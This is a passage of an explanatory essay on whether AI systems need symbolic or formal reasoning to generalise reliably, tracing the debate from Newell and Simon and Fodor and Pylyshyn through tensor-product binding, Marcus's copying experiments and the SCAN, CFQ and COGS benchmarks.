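# Whether AI systems need formal and symbolic reasoning to generalise reliably

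## What it would mean for symbols to be required

Artificial intelligence developed in two traditions. In symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, people write facts and rules in a formal notation, and a program applies the rules to derive conclusions. In the other, people build a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, without anyone writing the rules. Today's strongest systems, including the language models behind chatbots, come from the second tradition, yet they do well at arithmetic, logic and programming, which seem suited to the first. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from this puzzle.

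The two traditions disagree most about situations unlike those a system learned from. One holds that a system can be reliably right in such situations only if it represents and applies explicit rules over symbols, while the other thinks that learning from enough examples is sufficient. *Symbolic structure* is a representation made of discrete parts with roles, on which rules act according to form, whatever the parts stand for. For example, anyone can rewrite x + y as y + x without knowing what x and y are. *Formal reasoning* is narrower and means deriving conclusions by explicit rules, so that a machine can check every step. A system can have symbolic structure without formal reasoning, for instance if it keeps track of who did what to whom in a story but then draws an invalid conclusion.

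### Networks, transformers and proof assistants

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes how each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity of the units that feed into it, and how a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the right ones. The network represents a word or sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

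A transformer is a network that processes sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). Its characteristic operation, attention, compares each position in the sequence with others and brings in information from the ones that match. Most large language models are transformers trained to predict the next token in a large body of text.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the model can write down a partial result and build on it. Reasoning models are language models trained to produce long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Normally no outside program checks whether the steps are valid as the model writes them.

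A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The user, human or machine, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language.

### A repeated word

Suppose a system receives two examples, "cat dog cat" and "sun cup sun", and must then complete "blick dax ...". The intended answer is "blick". Two very different kinds of system could have handled the examples.

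One is a table of word associations, which gives "cat" after "cat dog" and "sun" after "sun cup". A larger table, compiled from more text, could give the most likely next word for every phrase in that text. But "blick dax" does not appear in any text, so the table can at best guess a common English word, which has nothing to do with the pattern.

The other device is a rule over roles: first, second, first. To apply it, a system compares the places within each example and finds that the first and third hold the same item. It then attaches "blick" to the role of first word and "dax" to the role of second. Finally, it retrieves the item attached to "first" and writes it again. Attaching a particular item to a role in a rule, so that the rule applies to any item, is called *variable binding*. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in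 Large Language Models*, compare the retrieval step to dereferencing in programming, which is using a variable to retrieve the value stored under it. No step depends on particular words, so the procedure also works on unseen ones. Had the examples been "cat dog dog" and "sun cup cup", the same procedure would have produced "dax".

Researchers use this task, with the two patterns written ABA and ABB. Yang and colleagues drew their tokens at random from a model's vocabulary, so the model could not get the answer from statistics about particular words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) instead tests models on familiar words. In some of its training sets, certain words appear only in the A role and others only in the B role, and the test swaps the roles.

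Suppose "cat" and "sun" are always A-words in training, and "dog" and "cup" are always B-words. A learner could then identify the pattern from the last word of the example alone. If that word is an A-word, the learner repeats the first word of the next pair, and if it is a B-word, the learner repeats the second. This shortcut never fails in training, but it fails when the roles are reversed. If the example is "dog cat dog" and the pair to complete is "cup sun", the shortcut gives "sun", while a rule that compares the positions of words gives the correct answer, "cup".

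Binding is easier to picture in a program than in a vector. McCoy and colleagues give a toy example in which "dogs" is the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. The simplest way to represent "dogs jump" is to add them, which gives [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. One solution is to give each position its own slot. With the letters numbered A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, the pair CA becomes [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3]. A list of numbers can therefore carry symbolic structure, but it takes experiments to find out whether the lists inside a given network do.

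### Four ways for a test to differ from training

For decades, researchers tested a learning system by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) explain that a high score on such a test is weak evidence of any broader ability, because both parts are drawn from the same distribution and a system may pass by using rules of thumb or memory. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* means being right on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. The review sorts generalisation research into six types, which include changes of language and topic, but four kinds of shift matter most to the argument about symbols.

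In the mildest kind of shift, the pattern stays the same but the items that fill it are new, as with "blick" and "dax".

In a shift to new combinations, every part is familiar and only the arrangement is new. The ability to handle such a shift is called *compositional generalisation*. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) borrows a classic example: someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The paper tests whether a model can handle a pair of words that never occur together in training, though each occurs with other words. The underlying property is *systematicity*. A mind is systematic if being able to think one thing comes with being able to think its structural variants. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

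*Length generalisation* is the ability to handle problems longer or deeper than any in training. Someone who has practised adding three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones by the same procedure. Sentences can also grow deeper, as when "She knows that it's raining" becomes "He believes that she knows that it's raining", and so on without limit. Handling these longer problems only requires applying the same rules to the same kinds of parts more times, but each application is another chance for error.

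The last kind involves new rules or environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to act to discover what each move does and what counts as winning. Being able to apply a rule faithfully does not help until the player has worked out which rule is in force.

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes situations that are new to a system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer. A hand-written sorting program will sort lists that nobody has seen, but its author provided for all of them in advance. By Chollet's definition, a sorting program that has been proved correct does not generalise at all, because nothing about its task is uncertain. This complicates comparisons between the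 two traditions, because when a system with hand-written rules handles something its competitor cannot, some of the credit may belong to the person who wrote the rules.

### Three meanings of "required"

People who say AI needs symbols have meant at least three things, and a result that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

On the strongest reading, the system needs *built-in symbols*, meaning that designers must build variables, rules or a logic engine into its architecture because learning alone will not produce symbolic structure. The usual proposal is a *hybrid system*, also called a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to an explicit symbolic component. The network might turn a photograph into statements such as "the cup is to the left of the plate", and the symbolic component would then reason over them.

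A second reading requires only *learned symbols*. On this reading, an ordinary network will generalise reliably only if training leads it to form its own symbol-like mechanisms, such as one that stands for "first word" whatever the word is. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind. Implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only if it is one internally. Limitivists, including McCoy and colleagues, think networks approach symbol systems as a limit and in practice realise them approximately.

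How much the approximation matters depends on the task. A network that applies a rule correctly 99 times in 100 will look nearly perfect on one-step problems. On a problem that requires a hundred correct steps, it will succeed only about 37% of the time if its errors are independent. The case for calling this network a symbol user is therefore weaker for someone who cares about long problems than for someone who cares about short ones.

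On the third reading, the system needs *external symbols*: written notation, programs, solvers or proof checkers that a model uses outside its own network. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) gives a version of this view, treating symbols as primarily tools for communication between agents. An agent may also use them to talk to itself, but on this view the underlying thinking is not symbolic. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) observes that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers already serve frontier models, both as tools after training and as a source of feedback during it. External symbols often enter through the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. A language model with a proof assistant in its harness is also a hybrid system, even if its network was designed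 without symbolic parts.

A chain of thought is hard to classify. The model writes it and then reads it, so it consists of external symbols in a weak sense. But it is formal reasoning only if its steps follow explicit rules that a machine could check, and most chains of thought are written in ordinary prose.

Language models learn from text and code, which are already symbols, but this also does not settle whether symbols are required. Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that the training data is symbolic. They argue that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problems that minds and machines have to solve, but that the mechanism that solves them may not be symbolic.

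### Necessary, more reliable, or cheaper

"Required" can also be meant more or less strictly. In the strictest sense, it means that no system without symbols could do the job. One clear counterexample would refute that claim, but tests can't confirm it, because any test has finitely many questions and a large enough table of answers would pass it. Support for the claim has to come from an argument about what a class of systems can compute.

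A weaker claim is that systems with symbols are more reliable, meaning that they fail less often, or that someone can guarantee in advance that they will not fail in a certain way. Marra and colleagues stress that such guarantees are relative to a formal specification. A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes the theorem as written, even if that theorem is not the one its author meant to prove.

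The third claim concerns how much data a system needs to learn. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to prefer some of them. In an illustration by Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that "1,2 → 3" is a valid string. One thinks of the number line and guesses that "3,4 → 5" is also valid. The other notices only which characters occur and guesses "3,4 → 3". A bias towards rules stated in terms of roles might let a system learn from a few examples what an unbiased one learns from millions. Symbols would then reduce the data needed, perhaps by a lot, but they would not be necessary. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner is exposed to 10 million to 100 million words of language, compared with trillions for large language models.

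### Data and scale as the rival answer

The rival answer is that enough varied data and computation suffice, without any symbolic structure. Its best-known precursor is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation eventually performed better. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system discovers things, chiefly search and learning, and leave out what people have already discovered.

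Sutton argues against hand-built knowledge, which is not quite the same as symbols. He counts the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as a victory for computation. That program searched through discrete positions by the exact rules of the game, which is about as symbolic as a program can be. The essay also leaves open the possibility that a large network will find symbols without being told what to look for.

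So the full rival answer goes further than Sutton does. On this account, a network with sufficiently varied training handles "blick dax" because it has met thousands of odd words in thousands of arrangements, and the new case is close enough to old ones. A believer in learned symbols can reply that the rule over roles is itself the easiest thing to learn from such training, so variety would be how a network acquires symbols rather than a substitute for them. The two accounts may predict the same answer to "blick dax", but they differ on what an investigator would find inside the network and on what happens when a test is far from everything in training.

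### Whether capable systems become logical

Whether a system needs symbolic reasoning is a separate question from whether AI systems converge on logical reasoning as they become more capable, whatever their makers built in at the start. "Logical" could describe a system's behaviour, meaning that its conclusions agree with logic however it reaches them, or its method, meaning that it derives them step by step using explicit rules. A system's behaviour could become logical without its method ever doing so.

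If reliable generalisation requires formal reasoning, then any process that keeps selecting for success on unfamiliar problems will favour systems that reason formally, whether inside the network or with outside tools, so capable systems should converge on formal reasoning. Convergence alone would not show that it is required. They might all adopt it because their developers reward correct proofs, or because it is useful, just as nearly every literate society keeps written accounts although small ones can manage without them. But if systems kept becoming more reliable in unfamiliar situations while their reasoning stayed illogical, it would be hard to maintain that reliability requires logic.

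## 1956 to 2001: the argument that thinking needs symbols

In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, were working with the programmer Cliff Shaw on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The expressions in a proof can be any size, so the program needed a memory that could grow and be rearranged. They used list processing, in which an item in memory can hold the address of another item. The address is an arbitrary number, but the program can use it to reach whatever is stored there, and Newell and Simon took this as their model of a symbol.

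They also wrote the General Problem Solver, which kept its method separate from facts about particular tasks. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation did not yet apply, making it apply became a new goal. Many of these mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

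Twenty years of such programs led Newell and Simon to propose a general hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They define a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains expressions made of symbols, which are physical patterns, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process that the machine can carry out. General-purpose computers nearly fit this definition.

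Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent, and "necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They offer this as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and say they know of no way to prove it by logic alone.

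Their evidence that symbols are sufficient for thinking was the growing list of tasks that programs could do, including chess at the level of a serious amateur. They argued that symbols are also necessary by pointing to computer models of human problem solving and to the lack of any rival theory specific enough to test. The evidence for necessity was weaker. The models dealt with puzzles that people solve in steps they can describe aloud, where one would expect to find symbols, and recognising a face might work quite differently. A testable rival theory could also emerge later.

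The necessity claim is broad because it leaves open how the symbols get into the system. A trained network that formed its own symbols would satisfy it, as would a hand-written program. In practice, though, people wrote the rules for symbolic AI systems.

### Why expert systems were brittle

Expert systems, which became a commercial product in the 1980s, were the main test of hand-written rules. Programmers wrote the rules with the help of specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing serious infections, had several hundred, such as "if the organism has this stain, this shape and this need for oxygen, it is probably that species". Programs like this could do well within their field, but they were brittle, meaning they failed abruptly just outside it.

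One cause is that a rule applies only when its conditions match the facts as the program has recorded them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading defenders of symbols, acknowledge the complaint that a rule-based program usually can't do anything when no rule matches, whereas a person who half understands a task still does something reasonable. They reply, correctly, that symbol systems need not be all-or-nothing. MYCIN, for example, already attached degrees of certainty to its conclusions, but its developers still had to decide in advance which facts could matter.

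The people who wrote the rules could not foresee every exception. The rule that birds fly needs an exception for penguins, another for birds with broken wings and another for birds in cages, and the list never ends. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Hand-written rules therefore generalise to any new item of a kind that their writer foresaw, as with "blick" in the ABA pattern, but hardly at all to situations that the writer did not foresee. This is strong evidence that writing down enough rules is not a practical route to general intelligence. It leaves open whether a system that learns could manage without rules.

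### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

By the mid-1980s symbolic AI had a rival, known as connectionism. A group led by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland was training neural networks to do things that seemed to require rules, such as forming the past tense of English verbs. The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn argued that connectionism could not be a theory of how the mind works.

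They defend what they call the classical view, which makes two claims. The first is that mental representations are built out of smaller ones, so the representation of "A and B" literally contains the representation of A. The second is that mental processes work on this structure, so a single operation can take anything of the form "P and Q" and produce P.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A" through a link. The labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would not change how the machine runs. The link would not help the machine infer C from "C and D".

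The argument itself has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Classical symbol systems explain this, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts put together by the same rules.
3. A network either fails to explain it, or explains it only by implementing a classical symbol system.

If all three are true, connectionism is either inadequate as a theory of the mind or only describes the hardware on which a symbol system runs. McLaughlin (2009) presents the challenge as this kind of dilemma in *Systematicity redux*.

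**Is thought systematic?** Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A phrase book could teach you to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without teaching you to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. They think animals are generally systematic too, and would bet that few could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the one with the triangle larger than the square. They allow for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the shape of a predator as a whole.

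Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity as their premise because it is weaker than the premise of an older argument, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists rejected that older premise, pointing out how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity can be shown with short, ordinary sentences. It has exceptions, such as idioms, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does not tell you that someone who kicked the bucket has died. Fodor and Pylyshyn also admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Still, the premise is very plausible for simple thoughts about who did what to whom. However, it only concerns which thoughts people can have, and they may still reason badly with those thoughts.

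Symbols alone don't explain why people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A programmer could write a grammar with one list of names that may come before the verb and another of names that may come after it, and put "John" only on the first. The program would manipulate symbols according to their form, yet it would accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". The explanation works only if the rules refer to a broad category, such as noun phrase, wherever it occurs in the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children's grammars are like this at every stage, but that is a further fact about people, which having symbols doesn't guarantee. The classical view's real advantage is that a symbol system is systematic unless it is specially designed not to be, while a network with one node per thought needs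 special design to be systematic.

The weakest premise is that a network must either lack the explanation or implement a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a designer could follow a policy of never including a node for "John loves Mary" without one for "Mary loves John". They object that this policy is not an explanation without a mechanism that makes every mind follow it, and that the only known mechanism is a classical architecture.

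Systematicity might come from training rather than from the architecture. In ordinary language most names appear both before and after verbs, so a network that treats a name the same way in both positions will make better predictions than one that doesn't. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that this makes systematicity an accident of experience, when it looks more like a law about minds. That is a serious objection to a theory of human thought, but it matters less to someone building an AI system, at least until the system faces inputs very different from its training data.

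A network that merely implements a symbol system also matters more in AI than in psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that such a network is not a new theory of thought, just as scientists who model molecules don't claim to have a new theory of geology. But if a network learned to implement a symbol system, AI researchers would have the symbols without having to write the rules, something the builders of expert systems could not do.

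### John, Mary and the tensor product

Fodor and Pylyshyn also assumed that networks had no structured representations. Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had made many attempts to provide them. The most general was the work of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who says in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that he began it in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack.

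If a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, the order is lost, as it was with "dogs jump". Smolensky solves this by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. The multiplication used is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r, which is the table of every number in the filler vector f times every number in the role vector r. Its rows correspond to the filler (here, the person) and its columns to the role.

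Suppose the vectors are:

- John = [1, 2] and Mary = [3, 1]
- agent (the one who loves) = [1, 1] and patient (the one who is loved) = [1, −1]

For "John loves Mary", John ⊗ agent has the rows [1, 1] and [2, 2], and Mary ⊗ patient has the rows [3, −3] and [1, −1]. Adding them gives a single matrix for the whole sentence. For "Mary loves John", the products are Mary ⊗ agent, with rows [3, 3] and [1, 1], and John ⊗ patient, with rows [1, −1] and [2, −2]. The two sums are different:

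| Sentence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | [4, −2] | [3, 1] |
| Mary loves John | [4, 2] | [3, −1] |

(A full version would also bind "loves" to a third role, which would require longer role vectors.)

To find the agent, the network multiplies each row by the agent vector and adds the results. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing both by 2, which is the agent vector multiplied by itself in the same way, gives [1, 2], the vector for John. The same steps with the patient vector give [6, 2], which is divided by 2 to get [3, 1], the vector for Mary. For the other matrix, this method gives Mary as the agent and John as the patient.

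Retrieving the agent gives John without any of Mary because the two role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them together in this way gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the patient vector were [1, 0] instead, retrieving the agent would give John plus half of Mary. Smolensky proves that specially computed vectors still allow exact retrieval in such cases, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

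The method extends to sentences inside sentences, but the number of units it needs grows rapidly with each level. If fillers take 100 numbers and roles take 10, one level of structure needs 1,000 units, and each further level multiplies that by ten. Past a certain point, the bindings in a network of fixed size start to interfere with each other, and they become gradually less distinct. Smolensky regards this gradual decline as an advantage over a memory with a fixed number of slots, which can hold nothing more once the slots are full.

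This work refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that there were no serious proposals for putting constituent structure into networks. It also gives a mechanism for systematicity, since a network that can bind any filler to any role can represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary". But it assumes their main point, that the mind needs structured representations of some kind.

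It is less clear whether this also concedes that the network is just a symbol system. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a classical representation literally contains its parts, but the vector [1, 2] doesn't appear in the matrix for "John loves Mary", so the network has to compute it. Smolensky also wants the network to work on the whole pattern at once, balancing many soft constraints, rather than apply rules one at a time to the retrieved parts. In Smolensky's view, a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be faster and better at surviving hardware faults, but just as brittle. This looks like a real middle position, though the 1990 paper is mostly about how to represent structures and has much less on how to reason with them.

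It also barely addresses learning. Smolensky chose the binding operation, so the symbols are built in, even though they are vectors. He says that the learning methods of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network to find such representations by itself. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder listed several more networks proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

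### Copying even numbers

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the debate towards learning. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he accepts that common kinds of network can represent general rules, but argues that they can't learn those rules from examples the way people do.

The main test case is copying. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter by Marcus (2003) in *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001, uses four binary numbers as training examples, each paired with itself: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. The task is to say what goes with 1111, and people answer 1111. Copying is a good test because every new input requires a new output, so remembering old answers does not help.

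All four training numbers are even, so they end in 0 in binary. When Marcus trained networks to copy even numbers and then tested them on odd ones, the networks failed, typically answering 1110 to a number like 1111.

The reason is how training changes the weights. The simplest network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit. After each example, the learning rule changes the weight between an input unit and an output unit in proportion to the output unit's error multiplied by the input unit's activity. If the input is 1010 and the fourth output unit gives 0.5 when the right answer is 0, the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights to this unit from the first and third inputs fall by 0.05. The weights from the second and fourth inputs stay the same, because those inputs are 0.

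The fourth input is 0 in every even number, so the weights leading from it never change, however long the training lasts. The fourth output unit learns to give 0 whatever the first three digits are, and nothing in the training teaches it to give 1 when the input is 1111. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and outputs doesn't solve the problem, because the weights into the fourth output unit still respond only to that unit's own errors. Even if the other three output units have learned to copy perfectly, the fourth doesn't benefit.

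In decimal notation, 1111 is 15 and 1110 is 14, so the network behaves as if the rule were "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd numbers". That rule, which Marcus uses as an illustration, fits every training example, so the network's answer is not illogical. People differ from the network in their inductive bias.

Marcus concludes that these networks can't extend a rule outside their *training space*, roughly the range of feature values that appeared in training. If both 0 and 1 appeared in every position during training, a network may well copy a number that wasn't in the training data. It fails when the number has a digit that never appeared in that position.

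Marcus notes that the result depends on the design of the network. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, one link with a weight of 1 copies every number, odd or even. But such a network can learn only simple rules like this one, not arbitrary pairings such as the names and numbers in a phone book. Another solution is to make all the positions share the same weights, so that when the network learns to copy the first digit, it also learns to copy the fourth. Connectionists could fairly say that a network with shared weights is still a network, but Marcus could fairly reply that the designer has built in part of the rule, since a computer also copies a variable by doing the same thing to every bit.

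So the experiment shows that a network can perform well on familiar examples and still learn the wrong rule, and that something, whether architecture or more varied data, has to favour the right one. It doesn't show that networks need a separate logic engine. *The Algebraic Mind* does not reject neural networks either. Marcus argues against the view that they make symbols unnecessary, and proposes a network that implements operations on variables.

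### Infants and the ABA pattern

If the ability to apply a rule to any item is basic to the mind, it should appear early. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on the ABA and ABB patterns that researchers now try on language models. As Marcus describes the study, each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li" for ABA. The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables. Half followed the old pattern and half followed the other one. Each sentence came from a loudspeaker with a flashing light, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the light.

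The infants looked longer when the pattern changed. Those who had heard ABA sentences, for instance, looked longer when hearing "wo fe fe" than when hearing "wo fe wo". None of the test syllables had occurred in the first two minutes, so the infants could not have relied on which syllables followed which.

The infants might simply have noticed that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not. But in a further experiment, infants also distinguished AAB from ABB, which both contain one. They could have done this using only the last two syllables, but pilot data suggested that infants could also tell AAB from BAB, which both end in AB.

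Connectionists replied that none of this requires variables. If hearing already registers whether a sound matches an earlier one, then even new syllables have the familiar features "same" and "different". Some modellers first trained a network to report whether each syllable matched the one before, and it then learned to tell the patterns apart in unfamiliar syllables. Defenders of rules objected that the modellers had supplied the crucial relation themselves by marking each answer as right or wrong.

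The study is good evidence that infants can generalise a relation between positions to sounds that were not used in their training. But detecting sameness is much narrower than a general ability to apply rules, and Marcus does not think that people extend everything they learn to all cases. In one experiment, other researchers asked adults to point at targets with a computer mouse and secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The adults corrected their aim near those locations but much less elsewhere, which is roughly how a network might behave.

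The infants also had prior training, having heard people talk for seven months. They picked up a new pattern after two minutes in the laboratory, but the experiment could not show whether they were born able to compare syllables in this way or had learned to.

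## 2018 to 2023: testing networks on new combinations of familiar parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on examples about people that hardly needed testing, such as "John loves Mary". To test their argument on neural networks, researchers needed a language small enough to list in full, so that they could leave chosen combinations out of the training data and see whether a network handled them anyway. This mattered because by 2017 neural networks were the best machine translation systems, and most sentences people ask them to translate are new.

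### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) introduced a language of commands called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting and "thrice" means doing the action three times. Someone who knows what each word does can translate every command.

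The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a command one word at a time and carry forward a vector that summarises it so far. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs and divided the commands between training and test in three main ways:

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
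| New verb | "jump" alone, plus all commands without "jump" | All longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

These networks generalised well on the random split. One trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But after learning "jump", "run", "run twice" and "walk twice", the networks almost never got "jump twice" right.

When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" instead of "jump", the best accuracy was 90.3%. The action LTURN occurs in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data still showed how it fits into longer sequences. JUMP occurred only as the translation of "jump". In one network, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The vector closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

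One fair objection is that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands. With 8 of these commands, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn how "jump" combines with other words, but they needed many examples, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" would only need to be told that "jump" is a verb. The networks also made strange mistakes. One that did well on "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

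*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned the test, arguing that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Lake, Baroni and a colleague tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again concluded that recurrent networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better, but their errors followed no clear pattern.

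### CFQ and COGS

A test of new combinations should change only how the parts are combined. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure how closely a test meets this standard. For example, if the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", good test questions would be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which use the same parts in new combinations.

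If a part or combination makes up a share p of the training data and q of the test data, the divergence between the two sets is 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α), where the sum runs over all parts or all combinations. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for parts and 0.1 for combinations. With the lower value, the divergence depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all. For example, if there are only two combinations and one makes up 90% of the test data, the divergence is 0.15 when that combination makes up 10% of the training data and 0.87 when it never occurs in training.

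Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, which a model must turn into database queries. In the hardest splits, the divergence between training and test questions is about 0.02 for parts and 0.7 for combinations. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that transformers got almost everything right when the test questions resembled the training questions, but averaged only 20% on these splits. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls as divergence rises for architectures designed to handle new combinations.

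*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks on more varied English grammar. A network must turn a sentence into a logical form, so "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where x₁ is a cat and x₂ is the event of x₁ smiling. The test covers 21 kinds of gap in the training data. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Average accuracy was 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on sentences that tested the gaps.

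Most of the successes involved familiar words in familiar structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The networks scored almost zero when the structure was new. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared in training only as grammatical objects, and the networks failed when such a phrase was the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". They also failed on sentences with more levels of nesting than any in training. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped with new words but not with new structures.

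However, the scores may exaggerate how badly networks handle meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the notation for logical forms greatly affected accuracy, so some failures may come from difficulty writing the notation.

### What raised the scores

Some researchers changed the architecture. The network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Some hybrid systems reached 100% on SCAN, but Csordás and colleagues point out that solutions designed around SCAN had limited success on other datasets.

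Data augmentation adds artificial training examples without changing the network. A program might take "walk twice", replace "walk" with "jump" and make the corresponding replacement in the translation. This can work, but whoever writes the program needs some way to decide which words are interchangeable, and the ability to decide this is much of what the test was supposed to measure.

Many of the networks had been badly trained, which was the most awkward finding for the pessimists. Kim and Linzen stopped training when performance on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving, which happened early. When Csordás and colleagues trained the same system for longer, its accuracy on COGS rose from 35% to 65%. With other ordinary adjustments, they reached 81%. The original setup was also so unstable that a different random starting point could reduce accuracy to 2.5%.

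Csordás and colleagues also had their transformers represent word order by the distance between words instead of by absolute position. When SCAN's training commands could have up to 26 actions, their best transformer got every longer command right. With the original limit of 22, it got 20% right. About 80% of the test commands in that version contain combinations that never occur in training, so the network may have learned to handle length but not those combinations. The adjustments made almost no difference on the hardest CFQ splits. Poor training therefore explains much of the failure on COGS but very little of the failure on CFQ.

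### Learning from thousands of invented languages

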